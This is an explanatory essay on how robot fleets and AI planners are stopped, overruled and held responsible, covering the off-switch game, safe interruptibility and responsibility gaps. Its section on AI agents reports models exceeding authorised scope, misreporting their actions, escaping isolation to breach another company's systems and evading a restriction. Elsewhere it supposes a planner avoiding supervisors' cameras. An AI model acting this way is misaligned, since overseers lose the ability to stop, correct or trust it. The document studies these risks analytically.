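Passengers often see a danger before anyone else but can do little about it. In Wuhan they could open the doors, but The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that some were reluctant to step into heavy traffic and called the police. A stop button would not have helped them, because their cars had already stopped. They needed a button that would make the car drive to the nearest safe place without relying on the company's servers.

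Bystanders in a factory may have more control than passengers in a driverless taxi. Anyone there can stop a machine by breaking the beams of a light curtain, or by pressing the pause button that some warehouse carts have. In the street, a bystander can stand in front of a taxi and rely on its sensors, or make a phone call. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the Cruise crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called them.

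A stop button on the outside of every taxi would let bystanders stop it more quickly, but it would also let a thief or prankster strand a passenger somewhere unsafe. A company could limit the harm by making the button hold the car for a minute and open a voice line to staff, who would decide whether the car should stay stopped. The car would also need a rule for what to do if the staff did not answer.

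Police and firefighters need to be able to hold a car still and to move it out of the way. In the Cruise crash, rescuers used a voice link in the taxi to ask remote staff in Arizona to immobilise it while they freed the woman. Their safety under the car therefore depended on that link and on a contractor hundreds of miles away. A physical isolation switch that firefighters know how to find would remove that dependence.

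Getting a car to give way can be just as urgent. In August 2023, a Cruise taxi with a green light failed to yield to a fire truck with its siren on, and the two collided. A siren is an instruction to everyone on the road, but a robot receives it only through its own sensors. If a car has already stopped, crews need a way to move it without first calling customer service.

### When instructions conflict

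The more people who can instruct a robot, the more often their instructions will conflict. Factories handle this by giving a stop priority over every order to move and keeping it in force until a person deliberately resets it. In Ding and colleagues' robot cell, someone has to clear the light curtain or release the emergency button, and then confirm on a control panel, before the robot can resume.

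Requiring a deliberate reset after a stop also protects against messages that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a supervisor sends "continue" and then "stop", but the network delivers the stop first. Without the reset requirement, the robot would obey "continue" when it arrived and drive off. The safety messages in the Siemens cell also carry sequence numbers, so the receiving software can detect one that is missing or out of order.

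On a road, stopping may be more dangerous than moving, so the factory rule is not enough. Instructions can also conflict. A firefighter might want a taxi to stay still because somebody is underneath, while a remote assistant tells it to pull over because it is blocking an ambulance. Obeying whichever instruction arrived last would leave the outcome to chance. The firefighter has better information, because the taxi's cameras may not show what is under it, so the taxi should stay still until the firefighter releases it.

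By the same reasoning, a police officer waving a taxi through a junction should take priority over a remote assistant telling it to wait. But the taxi may not be able to tell an officer from someone in a similar jacket. Stopping on a stranger's instruction usually delays the taxi by a few minutes, whereas crossing a junction on one could kill someone. Instructions to move therefore need stronger proof of identity, such as a code that the police control room can issue.

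Rules inside one car can also conflict. The Cruise taxi requested guidance, but it was also programmed to clear the lane after a side impact. Clearing the lane took priority because of a design decision made long before the crash. Engineers can look for such conflicts in advance by asking what happens when each pair of rules applies at once.

A stop order for a whole fleet needs its own definition, because halting a thousand taxis wherever they are would cause a larger version of the Wuhan stoppage. In most emergencies, the order should make each car stop accepting new passengers and drive to the nearest place where it can park. That takes minutes, so the supervisor also needs a way to halt the cars immediately when the driving itself is dangerous, for instance if a faulty update makes them run red lights.

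### Remedies and what they cost

A robot can run a timer that restarts with every message from its command network. If the timer runs out, the robot treats the link as lost and responds by itself. The humanoid in the Siemens cell, for example, stands still. Engineers have to choose how long the robot should wait. A cart moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 0.75 metres before a half-second timer runs out, and 7.5 metres before a five-second one does. But the shorter timer causes more false alarms. If each of two hundred carts loses contact for one second every hour, half-second timers would cause 200 stops an hour and five-second timers none.

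A taxi that loses its network link on a ring road should be able to reach the roadside on its own rather than stop where it is. China's draft standard would require vehicles to handle this kind of situation onboard. Armed forces may want some weapons to continue their mission without a link, which raises separate problems.

A stop that works without the network can still depend on software. In the Siemens cell, the program that receives the stop message runs on the humanoid's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating. The balancing software then has to carry out the stop. A fault in either program could make the stop fail.

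Another remedy is run-time assurance, in which a simple onboard controller takes over from a complex one before the robot gets into a situation that the simple one can't handle. The complex controller, perhaps a neural network, may drive the robot as long as a monitor calculates that the simple one could still bring it to a safe state. For a car approaching an obstacle, the monitor would switch when the remaining distance $x$ satisfies

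$$x \leq v\,t_s + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $t_s$ is the time needed to switch and $m$ is a safety margin. At 13 metres a second, with a tenth of a second for switching and a margin of 3 metres, the simple controller would take over about 18 metres from the obstacle. The remote supervisor at the start of this section needed 82 metres. Engineers also have less to verify, because the safety of the stop depends on the monitor and the simple controller, whatever the neural network does.

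A humanoid's condition for switching is too complex to write in one line, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate it. The network learns which states allow a fixed fallback controller to reliably bring the robot to a stable posture, and the robot has to stay within those states. Using a learned monitor gives up part of the advantage. Ding and colleagues object that this kind of monitor provides only a probability and not the guarantee that certification requires.

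Run-time assurance also fails if the monitor relies on the same mistaken information as the controller it checks. A monitor given the Cruise software's picture of the scene would have allowed the pull-over, because that picture showed nobody under the car. The wheel-slip check did better because it used different evidence. A good monitor may therefore need its own sensors, which cost money. It also needs a margin wide enough for safety but narrow enough to avoid constant false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

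Fixed limits are simpler. Engineers can cap a robot's speed, confine it to an area or keep it from moving after a collision until a person has checked it. Universal Robots' arms can have two sets of limits, one for full-speed work behind guards and a stricter one for work close to people. Speed limits are especially effective because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Halving the speed of the taxi in the first example, from 13 metres a second to 6.5, would let it stop within 38 metres instead of 82. But each trip would take up to twice as long, so the company would need more cars to carry the same number of passengers.

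An intruder in the command network could reach every robot connected to it. This is another reason to store each robot's limits on the robot itself and require physical access to change them. The drawback is that nobody can relax the limits remotely when circumstances change. A taxi confined to one district, for example, could not leave it to avoid a flood until someone drove out and unlocked it.

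Companies can also install new software on a few robots before the rest. If a faulty version stops every taxi that runs it, a trial on ten cars blocks ten lanes, whereas a release to a fleet of 1,000 could block 1,000. Trials are much less likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, ten cars driving around the clock for a day have only a 2.4 per cent chance of revealing it, while the whole fleet would run into it about every ten hours. The ten cars would have to drive for 125 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the update fixed a dangerous fault in the old version, the other 990 cars would keep that fault for those four months. A trial on 100 cars would take less than two weeks but expose ten times as many passengers to the risk.

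Staged updates do not protect a fleet from the failure of a server or mobile network that every car uses. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost their link to the cloud, even a very cautious release of new software would not have kept them from stopping in their lanes.

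## Would a commanding AI accept being overruled?

A robot can obey a stop command while its command network carries on with what the supervisor wanted to prevent. Suppose a supervisor sees on camera that a drum of solvent is leaking and halts cart 31, which is on its way to collect the drum. The cart stops within a metre. The planner records that cart 31 is unavailable and reassigns its task to cart 58, which lifts the drum two minutes later.

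The system worked as designed. Planners reassign tasks so that a flat battery does not hold up the work, and the supervisor's stop gave this planner the same information as a flat battery would. The supervisor objected to the task, but the stop applied only to the cart. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts AI agents with escalators. Pressing the red button beside an escalator ends the danger, whereas stopping an AI system at one point may leave the same activity running elsewhere.

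A stop message can prevent this by specifying whether it covers the cart, the task, an area of the floor or the whole goal. A supervisor in a hurry won't take the time to specify this, so the message needs a default scope. The safer default freezes the task along with the cart until a person releases it. But many stops have trivial causes, such as a dropped glove, and each would then delay a delivery until somebody looked at it.

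A clearer message is enough for a planner that only lacked information, but it may not work on one whose training or calculations favour plans that people are less likely to stop.

### Why a stop can count as an obstacle

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. If engineers reward a fleet planner for completed deliveries, a halted cart adds nothing to the score, so any habit that makes halts rarer tends to raise it. The planner needs no fear or survival instinct to learn such a habit, because being stopped prevents it from completing its task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The planner might, for instance, learn to route carts away from the cameras that supervisors watch most closely.

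Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. These interventions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job.

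A capable system won't necessarily resist a stop. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may serve one of a system's goals but conflict with others, such as respect for people's preferences. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what is in its mouth but drops it when asked. A system could likewise prefer to finish a task unless someone tells it to stop. Thorstad is writing about AI catastrophes, but the argument also applies to warehouses. It is weaker for a planner scored only on deliveries, which has no reason to respect a stop unless engineers give it one.

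### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine does better by leaving its off switch alone. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It moves first and can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

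Suppose a planner could send a line of carts through a corridor. With probability 0.9 this is worth +10, and with probability 0.1 it is worth −20, perhaps because visitors are there. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth, on average,

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$$

A person who always judges correctly would permit the good plan and block the bad one, so waiting for that person is worth

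$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$$

The machine gains 2 by waiting because the person's decision gives it information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting always benefits the machine if the person judges perfectly and, as far as the machine knows, the action could be either good or bad.

Real judges make mistakes. If the person errs at rate $e$, both by blocking good plans and by permitting bad ones, waiting is worth

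$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.1 \times 20\,e = 9 - 11e$$

This is more than 7 only while $e$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Waiting is worth 7.9 if the supervisor gets one decision in ten wrong, but only 6.25 if the supervisor gets a quarter of them wrong. The same supervisor's error rate might be below 0.18 at the start of a shift and above it at the end of a long night. A planner that followed this calculation would bypass its supervisors when they were tired or overloaded, which is often when the fleet is in trouble.

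The kind of mistake matters too. If the supervisor catches a share $c$ of the bad plans and blocks a share $s$ of the good ones, waiting is better only if

$$2c > 9s$$

A supervisor who approves everything catches no bad plans and blocks no good ones ($c = s = 0$), so waiting for approval is worth the same as acting without it. A supervisor who rejects plans at random is worse than no supervisor. One who catches 59 per cent of bad plans is worth waiting for only if they block fewer than about 13 per cent of good ones.

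These calculations also assume that asking causes no loss. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, the highest tolerable error rate falls from 0.18 to 0.09. If it reduces the payoff by 2, waiting is never worthwhile, even with a perfect judge.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. Suppose the planner puts the chance that the corridor plan is good at 0.99 when it is really 0.9, and the supervisor errs 5 per cent of the time. The planner calculates 9.7 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it goes ahead. The true values are 7 and 8.45. *The Veto Variable* (2026) names an overconfident agent and an irrational human as the two conditions that weaken the result. Making the machine very uncertain is an imperfect remedy, because it then fails to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of options, and a fleet planner has many.

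The result also depends on the machine's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the game assumes the machine already aims at what is good for the person, and that building such a machine is a difficult open problem. If a planner maximises deliveries, a supervisor's veto gives it no information about how to make more of them. Even a machine with the right aim may have less reason to wait if it can get the same information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable the switch, get the information it needs, and then decide.

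They also give a case in which nobody should have the switch: a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. But a tired supervisor usually has information the planner lacks, and the planner's estimate of $e$ could be as wrong as its estimate of the corridor. It seems better for the company to measure its supervisors' errors and reduce their workload, and for every robot to obey a stop command regardless of what the planner calculates. The calculation would then determine only which plans the software submits for approval. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how to make that choice when human oversight is limited.

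### When the machine sees more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption. In their example, an AI assistant helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

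| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person has to answer without seeing the code. Their best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The best arrangement, with an average of 7/4, is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. This bypasses the person half the time, even though they are perfectly rational. It works better because old code can do little damage, and a person who is asked now knows that the code is new.

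Fleet planners and supervisors also have different information. The planner has the position of every cart, while the supervisor may know that a school party is due at ten. Garber and colleagues show that the machine can always defer without loss if the person has all the information it has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the information the person has.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the assistant ask for approval less often, contrary to what a designer would expect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version raises the average from 1 to 4/3. But under the best arrangement, the assistant then runs some code without asking that it would previously have submitted for approval. A better dashboard might therefore lead a planner to ask less often. If the machine could report everything it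 observes, always asking would again be among the best arrangements, but a supervisor of two hundred carts couldn't absorb that much information.

Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, a rational person, questions that carry no penalty, and a machine and a person who share payoffs. Under those assumptions, bypassing the person is in the person's interest. Garber and colleagues prove by example that such cases exist but leave open how often they arise in practice. Payoffs also rarely include everything people care about, so a machine that maximises them may neglect something important.

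### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game concerns a machine that has already worked out its best move. Orseau and Armstrong ask how repeated stops affect a machine that is still learning. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going outside for boxes despite being stopped repeatedly.

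Whether a program is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values each new situation by the best action available there, even if an interruption forced the robot to do something else, so the forced action doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually took, so it learns to expect interruptions and avoid them. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses an action drawn from its own uninterrupted behaviour.

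The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that tries every action in each of them repeatedly. They also assume that the engineers rewarded the right things. Constant interruptions could prevent the robot from trying everything, so it has to ignore some of them during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around people. One schedule that satisfies the proof allows it to ignore up to one interruption in ten after 100 visits to a situation, and one in a hundred after 10,000.

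This approach also conflicts with the off-switch game, in which the machine should treat a stop as evidence of what people want. A safely interruptible robot ignores that evidence, so it doesn't learn to stay out of the rain, and someone has to keep bringing it inside. Engineers could compromise by reviewing the record of stops and changing the robot's rules themselves, for example to keep it indoors when it rains.

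Fleets pose a further difficulty because one robot can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, since that keeps the traffic moving. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he still can, but he is afraid to because Bob's car is too close.

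Applying Orseau and Armstrong's method to each car separately does not solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that suitable learning rules are enough if every robot can observe what all the others did. If each robot sees only its own actions, the same rules fail even in a very simple game. The remedy is to signal every robot whenever someone interrupts any of them, so they can all discard what they experienced at that step.

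A central command network could easily send the signal, but it might not reach every robot in a distributed swarm. Much of the robots' experience could also be discarded. If people interrupt each of two hundred carts in 1 per cent of its steps, independently of the others, only about 13 per cent of steps are free of interruptions. The proofs cover programs that keep a table of values for a finite number of situations, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks for later work.

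### What AI agents have done

Tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026 show AI agents exceeding their authority, but most of them involve software working on computers, not robots.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described how hard it is to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

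That fits the idea that a system trained to finish tasks may treat a limit as another obstacle, although OpenAI has not yet established the cause. The inaccurate reports may be the worse problem for supervisors, because they have no reason to intervene if they receive a false account of a fleet's work.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model carried out unauthorised simulated attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or was not expressly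 forbidden. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

Agents have also crossed limits outside simulations. Perez recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had no authority over the agents, stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI, which had that authority, didn't trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later.

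In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In those two and a half hours, the planner for two hundred carts would make about 7,500 assignments.

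Thorstad warns against reading too much into such evidence. In the most thorough test of whether models accept shutdown, three of thirteen models usually kept working. A clear instruction to comply stopped this entirely or almost entirely in two of them, and another team stopped it in three leading models by explaining how to shut down or why. The task involved no serious harm. These results suggest that some apparent resistance comes from unclear orders, like the one that halted cart 31 but not its task. They do not explain the cases in which GPT-6 Astra crossed a clear limit.

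It is uncertain how much of this would apply to robots. A fleet planner built on a similar model might have the same tendencies, and it would command machines that can hurt people. But a checker like Liu and colleagues' can restrict the planner to a list of permitted steps, which is harder with an agent that has open access to a computer. In the closest robot case so far, the planner in their simulation changed an order without telling anyone, swapping the helipad for the drop-off point, but it did not resist a stop.

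### Should a machine be able to refuse?

A perfectly obedient fleet of robots can do great harm if the wrong person commands it. A security manager could order patrol robots to follow a journalist home, or an officer could order drones to fire on people who are surrendering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a machine's acceptance of human correction and its net benefit to people are logically independent, meaning that neither guarantees the other.

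Replacing people with robots makes this worse. An officer who orders two hundred soldiers to commit a crime risks some of them refusing, warning the victims or reporting the order. Using robots under a command network removes each soldier's chance to refuse, unless engineers build in another safeguard.

Robots already refuse orders for practical reasons. A warehouse cart can reject a load it can't lift, and a Waymo car can reject a path its sensors show to be blocked. The debate is about whether moral and legal reasons should count as well. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz argued that they should in a 2017 article, "The Case for Robot Disobedience". *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) discusses "intelligent disobedience" for robots in a care home. The term comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command to walk into traffic.

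*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that correctly infers what its owner wants can serve the owner's interests better than one that follows orders literally. But this advantage shrinks if the robot has the wrong model of what the owner cares about, and the paper suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience.

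The main objection to refusal is that software may judge lawfulness badly. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the software refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would wrongly refuse about a hundred and rightly refuse one at most. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also provoke refusals to paralyse the fleet. And it is hard to teach a machine to disregard some orders without risking that it will disregard those meant to correct it.

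A limited right to refuse would meet much of this objection. The software could decline to start a harmful action, hold the robots in a safe state and send the order to a second person who doesn't report to the first. In the example, that person would review about a hundred orders to catch one unlawful one, which is worthwhile if the unlawful order could kill someone. The software could not refuse stop orders, so a supervisor could always halt the fleet. But rescue drones would then also comply if a corrupt commander unlawfully ordered them to abandon people in a flood.

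Engineers would also have to choose between fixed rules and the software's own judgement. A ban on firing inside a marked hospital area is easy to inspect and test, and its writers keep control of it. But it doesn't protect a hospital that opened yesterday in a school gymnasium. A language model might recognise that hospital from the beds and red crosses, but it might also identify one where there is none. For civilian robots, and for decisions to hold fire, such a mistake usually causes only a delay, so the model's judgement could be enough to pause an action and ask a person, but it should not be enough to start one.

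## Who is responsible when a commanded robot does harm?

Even a planner that pauses to ask a person will sometimes send a robot somewhere it hurts somebody. Suppose a company delivers groceries with sixty small wheeled robots. The command network reroutes one of them along a shopping street because it has learned over three months that this route saves four minutes. A street market has narrowed the pavement there. The robot steers around a pushchair and knocks over a woman with a walking stick, who breaks her hip.

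Five parties had a part in this, and each has a defence.

| Party | Contribution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | A planning model that keeps learning from delivery times | The buyer chose what the model should optimise |
| The robot's maker | Sensors, brakes and onboard controller | The robot passed its tests, and its manual says that they did not cover dense crowds |
| The firm that joined the two | A map with pavement widths but no information about crowds | The fleet company approved the map |
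| The fleet company | The goal of fast delivery, and one supervisor for sixty robots | It relied on expert suppliers |
| The supervisor on duty | Ten seconds to veto the new route, which passed without a veto | The screen showed only a line on a map |

Longo describes the same pattern in AI systems generally. Testers say the system met every requirement, managers say they took expert advice, and operators say the system acted by itself. All of these defences may be true, which makes it difficult to assign responsibility.

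### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to answer, although it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. The best-known arguments for such gaps come from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Together they amount to this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
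2. None of the people involved had enough of both.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible, although somebody ought to be.

Matthias notes that if someone uses a candle properly and burns down their house, we hold them responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. An operating manual similarly passes control from the maker to the user by listing what a machine will do. But no manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents couldn't have expected it. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so engineers cannot remove them all beforehand.

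Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, or if it has since learned to make choices they could not predict. Holding them responsible, he says, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that the commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer did not control the aircraft's choice, and that punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults in command do not fully control them, but too immature to be responsible.

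The claim that somebody ought to be responsible rests on comparing the robot with a person. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap so that one exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A human courier who pushed a trolley into the woman would have been responsible. Himmelreich admits that his definition also covers harm done by animals, so he wonders whether every such gap is a moral problem. When a dog bites someone, we usually ask what its owner should have done.

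### Did anyone have enough control?

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but argues that someone did have control. In his account, a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen whenever they gave a certain order and never when they did not. The fleet company did not control whether robot 12 hit this woman, since the robot would have missed her if the crowd had been slightly different. But the company did control whether robots drove among pedestrians and could hit someone, because they would have hit nobody if it had kept them in the depot.

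Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, yet he is plainly responsible. Since his responsibility could be explained by his intent to kill, Himmelreich adds a second example, in which a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander may have done nothing blameworthy, but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and argues that those who deploy a risky machine are answerable in the same way.

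Matthias had considered a reply of this kind and rejected it in a footnote. Knowing how often lifts perform well, he wrote, does not guarantee that a particular lift will, so statistics do not settle who is responsible. But statistics can tell a company a great deal. If its robots injure one pedestrian in every 500,000 trips and make 730,000 trips a year, the probability of at least one injury in a year is

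$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{500{,}000}\right)^{730{,}000} \approx 0.77$$

The company cannot foresee who will be hurt, but it knows that someone probably will be. It can also reduce the expected number of injuries by running the robots more slowly or on fewer trips. That seems enough to make it responsible for the risk, even if it isn't enough to blame a particular manager for a particular injury.

Himmelreich's argument works less well for the other parties. He assumes each commander has a separate area of control, but five parties shaped this trip. If the developer had refused to sell its model, the fleet company might have bought a similar one and the robots would have driven anyway, so his test fails to show that the developer controlled the risk. He also discusses control but not foresight, so a company could still argue that it could not have known about a danger its suppliers had hidden.

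Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as they are for artillery shells that may land off target. He sees a responsibility gap only when a machine really chooses for itself, based on something like its own aims. A planner that shortens grocery trips is much closer to an artillery shell, so his argument leaves little room for a gap in this case.

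Matthias's responsibility gap depends on the planner learning while it works. The company could have prevented the gap by freezing the model and testing each new version before deploying it. Matthias replies that some tasks change too fast for frozen software, and that society will not give them up. His examples include traffic control and medical diagnosis in places without a specialist. Saving four minutes on a grocery delivery is a much weaker reason to let a planner keep learning, and a company that accepts the extra uncertainty for that should answer for the results.

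### Is a gap always a problem?

Several philosophers think the worry about a responsibility gap is exaggerated. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no such gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can include new kinds of machine. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also see no gap, arguing that a harm may be blameless, and that if it is not, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

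Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, takes a position between these and the pessimists, arguing that gaps may exist but need not trouble us. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, finds this incoherent, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that responsibility is missing where it should exist, so nobody can consistently accept the gap and be untroubled by it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps should be welcomed.

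Champagne is right about the word, but we still need to know whether the woman's injury was an accident or the result of carelessness. If it was a pure accident, nobody ought to take the blame, so there is no gap in blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. We accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge but are still arguing about what it means for AI. A city would have to decide, for instance, whether one injury in 500,000 deliveries is a low enough rate.

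An average can also hide who bears the risk. People with walking sticks or poor sight may be much more likely to fall when a delivery robot swerves, and they may never have used the service. A robot delivery service could be safer overall than vans and still be unfair to them.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, challenges the assumption that we cannot punish a robot. Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it, but doubts that any of this would make it suffer in a way we could take seriously as punishment. In the delivery case, the company could retrain or scrap the planner, which might protect other pedestrians but would not give the injured woman an explanation or pay for her care. For practical purposes, the third premise stands, and people must answer for the harm.

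Someone of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. It would be reasonable to ask a director of the fleet company to sign such an undertaking, because a director can slow the robots down, close a street to them or hire more supervisors, and would then have a personal reason to do so. The supervisor can do none of these things, so asking the same of them would be unreasonable.

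### Four gaps

So far the argument has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that "responsibility" covers more than blame, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps. They also argue that software can cause these gaps without learning, so freezing the planner would not fully close them.

A culpability gap exists when a robot does harm but nobody deserves blame for it. A command network widens this gap somewhat because it involves more firms and makes the robots' behaviour harder to predict, which gives more people a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to be excused will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

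Moral accountability means being able to explain one's actions to others, whether or not they intend to blame anyone. If the woman asked a courier what he was doing on that street, he could tell her that he was late and thought he could squeeze through. The supervisor can tell her only that the network chose the route. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the similar example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI system's diagnosis to a patient. A command network widens this accountability gap considerably, because no person had a reason for choosing the street. The developer might be able to find out more, but firms often keep secret how their software works.

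Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from officials who dealt with citizens to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. The delivery network raises this problem even though a private company runs it, because pavements are public. A council that used to decide which streets could take delivery traffic may have left the choice to planning software whose settings it has never seen. The council could improve accountability by requiring the company, as a condition of its permit, to publish its routes and answer questions in public.

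Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. People may fail in it because they do not realise they have it, or because they lack the skill or the will to carry it out. In the delivery case, the developer thought the map would mark crowded streets, the firm that made the map thought the robot's sensors would deal with crowds, and the robot's maker thought the planner would avoid them. Command networks are prone to such misunderstandings because they combine parts from different makers, each familiar only with its own.

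This last gap deserves the most attention because closing it could have prevented the woman's injury, whereas closing the other three would help her only afterward.

### Many hands and the nearest person

Long before AI, the political scientists Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens called the underlying problem "the problem of many hands". In a large organisation, so many people contribute to an outcome that it can be impossible to find one who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and companies produced such culpability gaps without any machine learning.

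The problem can arise even if everyone does good work. Suppose a trip through a crowd is safe only if the model, the robot, the map, the company's settings and the supervisor all do their job, and each does so on 99 per cent of such trips. If the failures are independent, the share of trips on which all five succeed is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951$$

Each of the five parties can show a success rate of 99 per cent, but together they fail on about one trip in twenty. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, but none of the parties would learn the combined figure from its own tests.

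An organisation can manage this by deciding beforehand who is responsible for the whole system. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already assigns this responsibility for autonomous weapons. The five parties in the delivery case are bound by contracts but have no chain of command. The fleet company is the natural choice to take responsibility, because it selected the suppliers and decides each morning whether the robots go out. But it can do so only if the contracts require the suppliers to tell it what their products cannot handle.

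If nobody has settled who is responsible before a robot does harm, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

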